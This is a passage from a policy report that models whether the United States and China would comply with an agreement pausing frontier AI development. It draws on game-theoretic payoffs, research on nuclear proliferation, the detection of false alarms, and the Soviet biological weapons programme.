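Two of the model's assumptions may make cooperation look easier than it is. It assumes that cheating doesn't bring AGI any sooner, whereas a state attempting a real breakout would be trying to end the game before its rival could respond. It also assumes that retaliation begins in the next round, which requires quick and reliable detection.

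The interim returns may be an even bigger problem. When AGI is distant, restraint depends mostly on H exceeding K. But AI companies make money by releasing better models, so two racing countries might earn more in the meantime than two restrained ones. If mutual acceleration returned 1.2 a round in the example instead of 0.5, restraint would fail however distant AGI was. An agreement that let companies keep selling and improving products below the limit would help keep H high.

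### Personalist rulers and former rebels

There is no record of governments cheating on AI agreements, but political scientists have studied which governments sought nuclear weapons. Early research found little difference between democracies and autocracies in this respect. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argued that this comparison grouped together very different dictatorships. In a personalist regime, one person dominates the party, the army and the security services, whereas a junta or ruling party can restrain or remove its leader.

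Way and Weeks expected personalist rulers to want nuclear weapons more than other leaders do. A strong conventional army might overthrow the ruler, but a bomb programme puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are much less likely to stage a coup. The bomb also deters foreign governments from trying to change the regime. And few officials under a personalist ruler can object to the cost.

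Way and Weeks used two lists of nuclear programmes to study countries from 1946 to 2009. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 5.4 percent of their years, compared with 2.7 percent for all other regimes. On the other, the figures were 7 and 2.1 percent. After adjusting for the number of neighbouring states, military and industrial resources, and income, Way and Weeks estimated that the odds of pursuit were about five or six times higher under personalist rule.

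Those figures count every year of a programme, so a regime that spent decades failing to build a bomb has a large effect on them. One list, for example, has Libya pursuing a bomb from 1970 to 2003. When Way and Weeks looked only at decisions to start a programme, the risk in their basic model was about two and a half times as high for personalist regimes. But the lists contain only 15 and 17 starts, and some of the results were statistically weak.

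In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) examined whether 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 had taken part in an attempt to overthrow a government before coming to power. They expected former rebels to prize national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection and accept more risk.

In their model, former rebels have nearly a 25 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4 percent for otherwise similar leaders. Both figures are for a situation where pursuit is unusually likely, and the raw rates are much lower. In the 1980s, for example, 8.4 percent of the yearly observations for former rebels involved a nuclear programme, compared with 2.2 percent for other leaders.

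Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that the link between leaders' rebel pasts and bomb programmes held when they allowed for recent civil war, coups and personalist rule, and when they compared leaders within the same country. They needed these checks because violent politics could produce both rebels and bomb programmes. The within-country comparison could use only 621 of the 6,949 observations, because most countries never sought the bomb. Only 41 leaders in 16 countries sought it during the period, and the rebel label covers people as different as Saddam Hussein and Charles de Gaulle.

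Leaders in this study tended to start nuclear programmes early in their tenure. Iran's Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani did so in his first year in office and Libya's Muammar Qaddafi in his second. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest this is because institutions constrain leaders more as time passes. Another possible reason is that a bomb takes years to build, so a leader who expects to leave soon would be out of office before it was finished. If a breakout in AI took only a year, a leader could start one much later in a term.

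Both studies measure the desire for a powerful weapon, not willingness to break a treaty. Some of the programmes began before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed or in countries that had not joined it. A personalist ruler who wanted the bomb might have refused to sign, and would then be counted in these figures without having cheated.

It is also unclear how well the findings apply to the main AI powers. Way and Weeks classify China as personalist under Mao Zedong but not under Jiang Zemin, so a country's classification can change even when the ruling party doesn't. Applying their result to today's China requires judging how much power Xi has taken from other institutions. Superintelligence might appeal to a personalist ruler for the same reason as the bomb if it offered protection without a strong army, although its developers could also become a threat to the ruler.

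### Do democracies keep their promises?

Voters, courts and journalists might make a democracy's promises more reliable. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies tended to last longer than other alliances. Way and Weeks report a finding by Steven Miller and Scott Sagan that democracies' commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have been more durable. But Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies may be less reliable allies, because changing majorities can turn against an earlier government's promises.

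The Iran deal, which the United States left after a change of president, supports the sceptics. An open withdrawal at least warns the other side, and democracies might be better at avoiding secret breaches than at keeping every promise. But democracies can hide things too. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list of countries that pursued the bomb includes Britain, France, India, Israel and the United States, and they note that such programmes are among the most secretive even in democracies.

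This evidence is hard to interpret mainly because governments choose which treaties to join. A democracy that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so decades of compliance may show only that it never wanted them. Democracies may also choose allies whose interests match their own, in which case the alliances would have lasted under any form of government. If these choices explain most of the record, the record overstates how reliably a democracy would comply with a treaty that required a real sacrifice.

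An AI agreement would benefit much less from this selection. A trade treaty can work well without the countries that don't intend to comply, but a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without both the United States and China, so diplomats would press both to sign even if one of them had serious doubts.

### What patient policymakers prefer

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by giving everyone the same treaty. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues tested 509 students and 92 Americans with experience in policy or international business, including former members of Congress and trade negotiators. The researchers measured patience by offering each person 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. They also asked participants whether they would join an imaginary trade agreement.

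The policy professionals were more patient than the students on average, but patience had no clear effect on willingness to join the agreement in either group. More patient students did prefer to negotiate with more countries, accepting slower bargaining in exchange for larger benefits. This effect was small, with the most and least patient students differing by about a third of a step on a four-step scale.

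A later experiment, *No False Promises* by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, addressed cheating more directly. The researchers told 95 American policy professionals that their own country had a 50 percent chance of failing to meet its obligations, and the professionals' stated chance of joining the agreement fell by about 15 percentage points. The fall was only three points larger when the treaty included formal penalties, a difference well within the range of chance.

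The researchers think many participants feared damage to their country's reputation, or that other countries would stop cooperating in return. Both harms take years to appear, so they should matter most to patient people. More patient participants did react more strongly to the risk of default, with a rank correlation of −0.24 between patience and the change in willingness to join. The correlation is modest, and because the researchers could not assign patience at random, something else about patient people may explain it.

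The experiment also suggests that selection into treaties occurs, since people who expect their country to default are less inclined to sign. But the default in the scenario was a failure to comply, not a plan to cheat for a large reward. A leader who meant to use an AI agreement to hold back a rival would have a strong reason to sign it. The researchers recruited both groups of professionals through their own contacts and introductions, and asked all of them about trade.

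### Punishing the leader

If leaders discount penalties that fall on their successors, other governments could aim penalties at the leaders themselves. The political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith developed this idea around 2000. The cheated country refuses to cooperate with the leader responsible but offers to start again with a successor. Citizens of the cheating country then have a reason to replace their leader.

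In Gan's numbers, a country stuck in an open race gets a payoff of 1.0, and would get 2.5 if a new leader could restore the agreement. Replacing the old leader is therefore worth up to 1.5 to its citizens. They would lose much less than that by holding an election, but could lose far more in a revolution. The threat of replacement should work best against leaders whom voters or colleagues can easily remove, which would be one reason for a rival to trust a democracy's promises.

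Discovery of a breakout could also matter a good deal to the leader personally. Suppose a leader values staying in office at 2, and discovery would bring a 50 percent chance of removal. This adds an expected personal penalty of 1 and lowers the deterrence threshold from 32 to 22 percent. For a dictator with a 5 percent chance of removal, the threshold falls only to 30 percent. A president in a final term won't face another election, but impeachment or prosecution might still be a threat.

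Restoring cooperation under a new leader is harder after cheating on an AI agreement than after a trade dispute, because the new leader inherits the hidden data centre, the models trained there and the head start they bring. The injured country would have to insist that the successor surrender them before it restored the agreement. Otherwise, the cheating country could replace its leader and keep most of what it had gained. If the breakout had succeeded, the cheating country's citizens might not want to punish anyone for it.

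Threats against a ruler can also strengthen the motive to cheat. Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that two dictators lost their regimes and their lives after ending their nuclear programmes, which may give other authoritarian leaders a personal interest in keeping their own programmes. A ruler who expected the same fate would see AI as protection. Freezing a leader's foreign assets or refusing visas would be safer and would take effect while the leader was still in power, but these penalties are small compared with a chance at dominance.

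### Two reasons for haste

Fear of catastrophe can make people less patient. Tan describes a finding by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner that people discount the future more as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing that risk. A leader who discounts at 5 percent a year and also sees a 5 percent annual chance of a catastrophe that ends everything would value the penalty of 10 in five years at 6.1 instead of 7.8.

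This applies only to danger that the leader expects whether or not the state cheats, because T already includes the extra danger from a breakout. An agreement that made the world safer could therefore lengthen leaders' horizons and become easier to keep. News that it was failing would shorten those horizons. Tan's result, that a shared catastrophe may not deter the last stage of a race, holds however patient the rivals are.

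The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a different reason for haste in a 2026 paper on the best time to develop superintelligence. He argues that for people now alive, who will all eventually die unless medicine improves enormously, building superintelligence resembles risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Admiral Nagano made the same comparison for Japan in 1941. But under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

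About 60 million of the world's eight billion or so people die each year, so nearly 4 percent of humanity would die during a five-year pause. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by nearly 4 percentage points for the expected lives saved to equal those lost. In Gan's main example, a lone breakout raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent, so breaking out would still be a mistake by this standard.

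An elderly leader might have a personal reason to cheat even if almost everyone else alive would be safer waiting. Someone with a 30 percent chance of dying during the pause, who hoped that superintelligence would prevent that death, could think an extra 10 percent risk of catastrophe worth taking.

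## What if a state believes its rival is already cheating?

Most of the calculations so far are for a state whose rival is complying. A state that suspects its rival is cheating has less to lose by cheating too. If the rival has already broken out in secret, mutual compliance, worth 2.5, is no longer possible. A state that keeps complying and never finds out gets 0.6, which is less than the 1.0 it would get from the open race that was meant to deter it from cheating.

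Sanctions also become a weaker deterrent, because a government convinced that its rival cheated first will expect to prove it eventually and expect other countries to forgive its response.

### How much suspicion compliance can survive

Let θ (theta) be the chance, in a state's own estimate, that its rival is secretly cheating. Suppose each side has the same chance p of detecting the other's breakout in time, and that a complying state that does so restarts its own programme and gets R. Complying is then worth:

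(1 − θ)C + θ[pR + (1 − p)S]

If the state cheats, it faces either an honest rival that may catch it or a rival that is already racing:

(1 − θ)[pR + (1 − p)T] + θR

Complying is worth at least as much as cheating when:

**(1 − θ)[p(T − R) − (T − C)] ≥ θ(1 − p)(R − S)**

The square bracket on the left is what a state gains by complying if its rival is honest. The right side, leaving out θ, is what it loses by complying if its rival is cheating. The table is this report's own calculation, using the payoffs from Gan and no added penalty.

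| Chance of timely detection (p) | Gain from complying if the rival is honest | Loss from complying if the rival is cheating | Suspicion at which the state stops complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.004 | 0.272 | 1% |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 90% |

When the chance of detection is at the 32 percent deterrence threshold, a state barely prefers compliance even if it trusts its rival completely, so almost any doubt would make it cheat. Raising the chance of detection to 40 percent lets the agreement survive a great deal of mistrust. The money saved by building an inspectorate that only just meets the threshold is therefore not worth the added risk of cheating.

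A rival's inspectors deter a state from cheating, and the state's own inspectors reassure it that the rival is complying. Suppose the rival would catch the state half the time, but the state had no inspectors of its own. It would stop complying once it put the chance that the rival was cheating at 50 percent, instead of 67 percent. If its own inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching the rival, it would keep complying until its estimate reached 91 percent. A government that wants to reassure its rival therefore has a selfish reason to make its own sites easy to inspect, although openness also carries the security risks described earlier.

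A suspicious state could also leave the agreement openly, but it may prefer to stay and cheat in secret. If cheating has a 50 percent chance of being detected and the state thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival is cheating, complying is worth 1.31, leaving openly is worth 1.0 and cheating in secret is worth 1.33. The state would therefore cheat, which would make its rival's own suspicions correct. If any state caught cheating in secret faced a penalty of 0.6, whatever its excuse, and open withdrawal went unpunished, the state would instead comply until its suspicion reached 88 percent and then leave openly.

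### Frightened states and greedy ones

A 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis gives the best-known account of how mistrust can ruin cooperation between states that would both prefer it. It describes the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, the other responds, and both end up worse off. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attacking was easier than defending and states could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

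A state might start a hidden AI project as insurance, intending to use it only if its rival broke out of the agreement first. But an inspector would find the same chips, engineers and secrecy as in a bid for dominance.

Jervis's dilemma can arise between two states that only want to be safe. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), adds the possibility that one of them wants to exploit the other. In Kydd's model, a trustworthy state prefers to return cooperation and an untrustworthy one prefers to take advantage of it. Each knows its own type but has to guess the other's. A trustworthy state cooperates only if it thinks the other is likely enough to be trustworthy.

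In an illustration using Gan's payoffs, an ordinary government values a breakout at 3.2 and an ambitious one values it at 10. If the chance of timely detection is 40 percent, cheating against an honest rival is worth 2.32 to the ordinary government, less than the 2.5 from complying, but 6.4 to the ambitious one. The ambitious government therefore cheats whatever it believes about its rival, while the ordinary one cheats only out of fear, when it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 43 percent.

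But an ordinary government also has to consider that an ordinary rival might cheat out of fear. It could tolerate a 30 percent chance that the rival is ambitious. If it also sees a 20 percent chance that an ordinary rival is cheating out of fear, it puts the total chance of cheating at 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2), or 44 percent, which is just enough to make it cheat too. Two governments that both wanted the agreement could destroy it this way, because each correctly predicted that the other was afraid.

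Kydd's remedy is a costly signal, a gesture that a trustworthy state is willing to make and an untrustworthy one would rather avoid. A government might hand its undeclared chips to a neutral custodian. Suppose an ordinary government would do this 90 percent of the time and an ambitious one, which needs the chips, only 20 percent. A rival that had put the chance of facing an ambitious government at 50 percent would lower it to 18 percent after seeing the transfer. A speech promising restraint would lower that estimate much less, because either type of government could give it.

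### When an honest rival looks guilty

Gan's model assumes that every finding of cheating is true, but real monitoring would produce false alarms. Inspectors might notice unexplained electricity demand, a chip shipment that doesn't match the records, or a group of well-known researchers who have stopped publishing, and all of these can have innocent causes.

How suspicious an alarm should make a government depends on how common cheating is, which statisticians call the base rate. If a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is cheating, it should expect cheating in 50 of 1,000 such situations. Monitoring that catches 80 percent of cheats within a year would raise 40 alarms in those 50. If honest rivals set off an alarm 10 percent of the time, the other 950 situations would produce another 95. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30 percent, would be real. A minister who hears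 that the system catches 80 percent of cheats might easily think an alarm means an 80 percent chance of cheating.

| Suspicion before the alarm | After an alarm, if 10% of honest rivals set one off | After an alarm, if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 45% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% |

With a 40 percent chance of timely detection, a false alarm from the less reliable system would lead a government to start cheating if it had initially put the chance that its rival was cheating at 20 percent. If its initial estimate was 5 percent, it could keep complying.

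If an honest state has a 10 percent chance of triggering a false alarm each year, it has a 41 percent chance of triggering at least one during the five years of Plan A's pause. If governments treated every alarm as proof of cheating and abandoned the agreement, deterrence would also weaken. A 10 percent chance that honest behaviour ends in a race lowers the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.35 and raises the deterrence threshold from 32 to 39 percent.

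Making the system more sensitive can make this worse. If it caught 90 percent of cheats but also flagged 30 percent of honest rivals, an alarm would raise a government's suspicion from 5 percent to only 14 percent, and governments would learn to ignore the alarms. Adding a different kind of check helps more. Suppose inspectors visit the site after an alarm has raised suspicion to 30 percent. If inspectors are right nine times in ten, suspicion rises to 79 percent when they report cheating and falls below 5 percent when they report none. The right to inspect quickly could matter more to an agreement than a more sensitive alarm.

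A year without an alarm is also evidence, provided that the inspectors are good. With the system that catches 80 percent of cheats, such a year lowers a 5 percent suspicion to about 1 percent. If the system caught only 20 percent, the suspicion would fall only to 4.5 percent.

### Can states know too much about each other?

All of this assumes that better information helps an agreement, but earlier research on technology races gives some reason to doubt that. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and found that the danger grew as teams learned more about one another's capabilities. A team has a strong reason to skimp on safety if it knows a rival is just behind it, and may be less reckless if it doesn't know.

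*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, models how much safety each competing country would choose under different assumptions about what it knows of national capabilities. According to Gan, the paper is mainly about how the danger depends on uncertainty about capabilities and on how decisive winning the race would be. The model assumes the countries are already racing, so it does not test whether inspections would keep a pause intact.

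An inspector can report on compliance without revealing whose AI is ahead. Hearing that no training run exceeded the limit reassures a nervous government, but hearing that its rival's best model is two months behind its own might alarm it. Daley considers an agreement built around compliance reports, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. This would be weaker than a cap, since both could keep developing AI, but each would have less reason to assume the worst about a rival's new data centre.

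### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The largest known violation of an arms control treaty, a Soviet biological weapons programme, began while the treaty was still being negotiated, and Soviet officials told scientists who worked on it that the other side was cheating. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned such weapons altogether. According to slides from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Britain's original draft included verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

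The Soviet government decided to start a new biological weapons programme shortly before it promised to give up such weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, using natural diseases. The new programme would use genetic engineering to make diseases deadlier or harder to treat, and much of the work would take place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. When the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

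At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and Soviet officials gave false explanations for years. The outside world learned the scale of the violation only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop.

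Many people inside the Soviet biological weapons programme had reason to think the Americans had one too. For their 2012 history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists. All those from the secret laboratories had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to follow. According to CISSM, the KGB never gave the Biopreparat scientists any evidence for this.

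The United States had tried to show that it had stopped. It let American and foreign journalists watch the destruction of its stocks, and in August 1972 it invited four Soviet officials, led by the health minister Boris Petrovsky, to see former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas describes a theory that suspicious officials could still hold, that the old laboratories had closed but their work had moved to universities and private companies. No tour of the old buildings could disprove that. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have the same difficulty if the other side feared an undeclared data centre, because visiting every declared one could not rule it out.

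Ordinary American publications may have added to Soviet suspicions. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college ran an article about "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only some populations. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably read the American one the same way.

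### The American deception

American intelligence also falsely told the Soviet Union that the United States was cheating. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, secretly worked for the Americans. From about 1965, he and other agents passed on false information about which diseases the United States was turning into weapons. After Nixon's announcement, the false information also included a claim that the United States had kept a secret programme going. In mid-1971 the FBI described the operation to a group of State Department officials, one of whom alerted the National Security Council, and the operation ended. According to CISSM, it is unclear whether anyone sent Moscow a closing message, or what it might have contained.

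According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the American programme had never stopped. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that it may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Raymond Garthoff had asked earlier, in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), whether American intelligence had been a little too clever.

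There is little direct evidence that the deception mattered. CISSM reports that none of the available Politburo documents mentions it, nor does any account of the 1971 memorandum in which scientists proposed the new programme, and that none of the informants had heard of it. This isn't conclusive, because the Russian archives on the subject are closed. But the deception cannot have created Soviet interest in biological weapons, which had begun about 40 years earlier.

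### A cause or an excuse?

Several people gained from the claim that the Americans were cheating. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for modern biology, which had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported a crank theory of heredity. Former colleagues said that he had little personal interest in weapons. He is reported, perhaps wrongly, to have said that the party would not fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, needed an answer to colleagues who thought the country's many nuclear weapons had made the programme useless.

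Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, and fear of American cheating appears only as a claim the scientists made when asking for money. The others include the existing programme, the military's desire for any new Western technology and the good chance of keeping the work secret. He also infers, plausibly, that the heads of Soviet intelligence had seen enough raw reporting to know the American programme had ended, even if they told others it hadn't. A plan to surprise the United States with weapons it could not defend against also looks more like a bid for advantage than a defensive response.

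The Soviet case is a poor test of whether fear or greed mattered more, because under a treaty without inspectors both lead a state to cheat. In the worked example, a state without monitoring does better by cheating whatever its rival does, so a Soviet leader didn't need to decide whether the Americans were honest.

The belief was most likely an excuse for some of the people at the top and a sincere reason for many below them. Officials also passed it up to the leadership. In May 1990, Lev Zaikov, the party official responsible for the defence industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memorandum that described the programme and said the United States was doing the same thing. Gorbachev then told Western governments that the Soviet Union had no such weapons and that he had heard they did. A leader can sincerely hold a false belief about a rival because the officials who brief him depend on that belief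 for their budgets.

Gorbachev's role also complicates the theory of costly signals. He is Kydd's main example of a leader who won trust by making concessions that an aggressive state would have refused. His cuts to missiles and tanks were real, but advanced research on biological weapons continued throughout those years. A government that makes major concessions on one weapon may still be cheating on another.

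### Suspicions in Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials already have similar suspicions about AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that Beijing favours controls because it "intends to cheat". They reason that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China also trails in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite as precedents China's record on trade agreements, Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control.

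These precedents show that a state can sign in bad faith, but they are not evidence of what Chinese leaders have decided to do. The argument that China would gain by slowing others down also holds only if China can cheat successfully, because a pause that both sides kept would preserve the American lead. The claim about intentions therefore matters less than the same article's claim that verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inventory would show. This is a strong objection to banning particular uses of AI, but a weaker one to limiting training, because inspectors would enforce that limit by counting chips and checking what large clusters do.

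Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible. They admit that current controls have serious gaps, and cite a review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Their policy would require much better knowledge of where the chips are, as would an inspectorate.

Chinese officials have their own reasons for doubt. When American and Chinese delegations met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the conversation to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". According to a China-US Focus commentary, Chinese observers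 often think formal cooperation on sensitive technology carries more risk than benefit when distrust is this deep. An official in Beijing who read Dodge and Hochberg's advice to deny China AI "as broadly as possible" could reasonably feel the suspicion was correct.

Other writers accept that the distrust exists but reject the conclusion. The China-US Focus commentary argues that the two countries need a shared understanding of the risks more than they need trust, because an AI system that escapes control would not stop at a border. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, a deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for practical cooperation alongside competition. The same centre's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that scientists and policy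 experts from both countries have kept meeting unofficially and that many share the same concerns. Such meetings can't prove that a government is honest, but they may help each side recognise an innocent explanation from the other.

Shih and colleagues see verification as a way to make each country more confident that the other is keeping its commitments. They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which could be used together. If these worked well, even a very suspicious government might have reason to comply. Suppose officials in Washington put the chance of Chinese cheating at 90 percent. In the worked example, the United States would still do better by complying if each country's inspectors had at least a 74 percent chance of detecting cheating in time.

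Good inspectors could then change those officials' minds. With the monitoring system that catches 80 percent of cheats in a year, two years without an alarm would lower their estimate of the chance that the rival is cheating from 90 percent to 31 percent. With a system that catches only 20 percent, their estimate would still be 88 percent.
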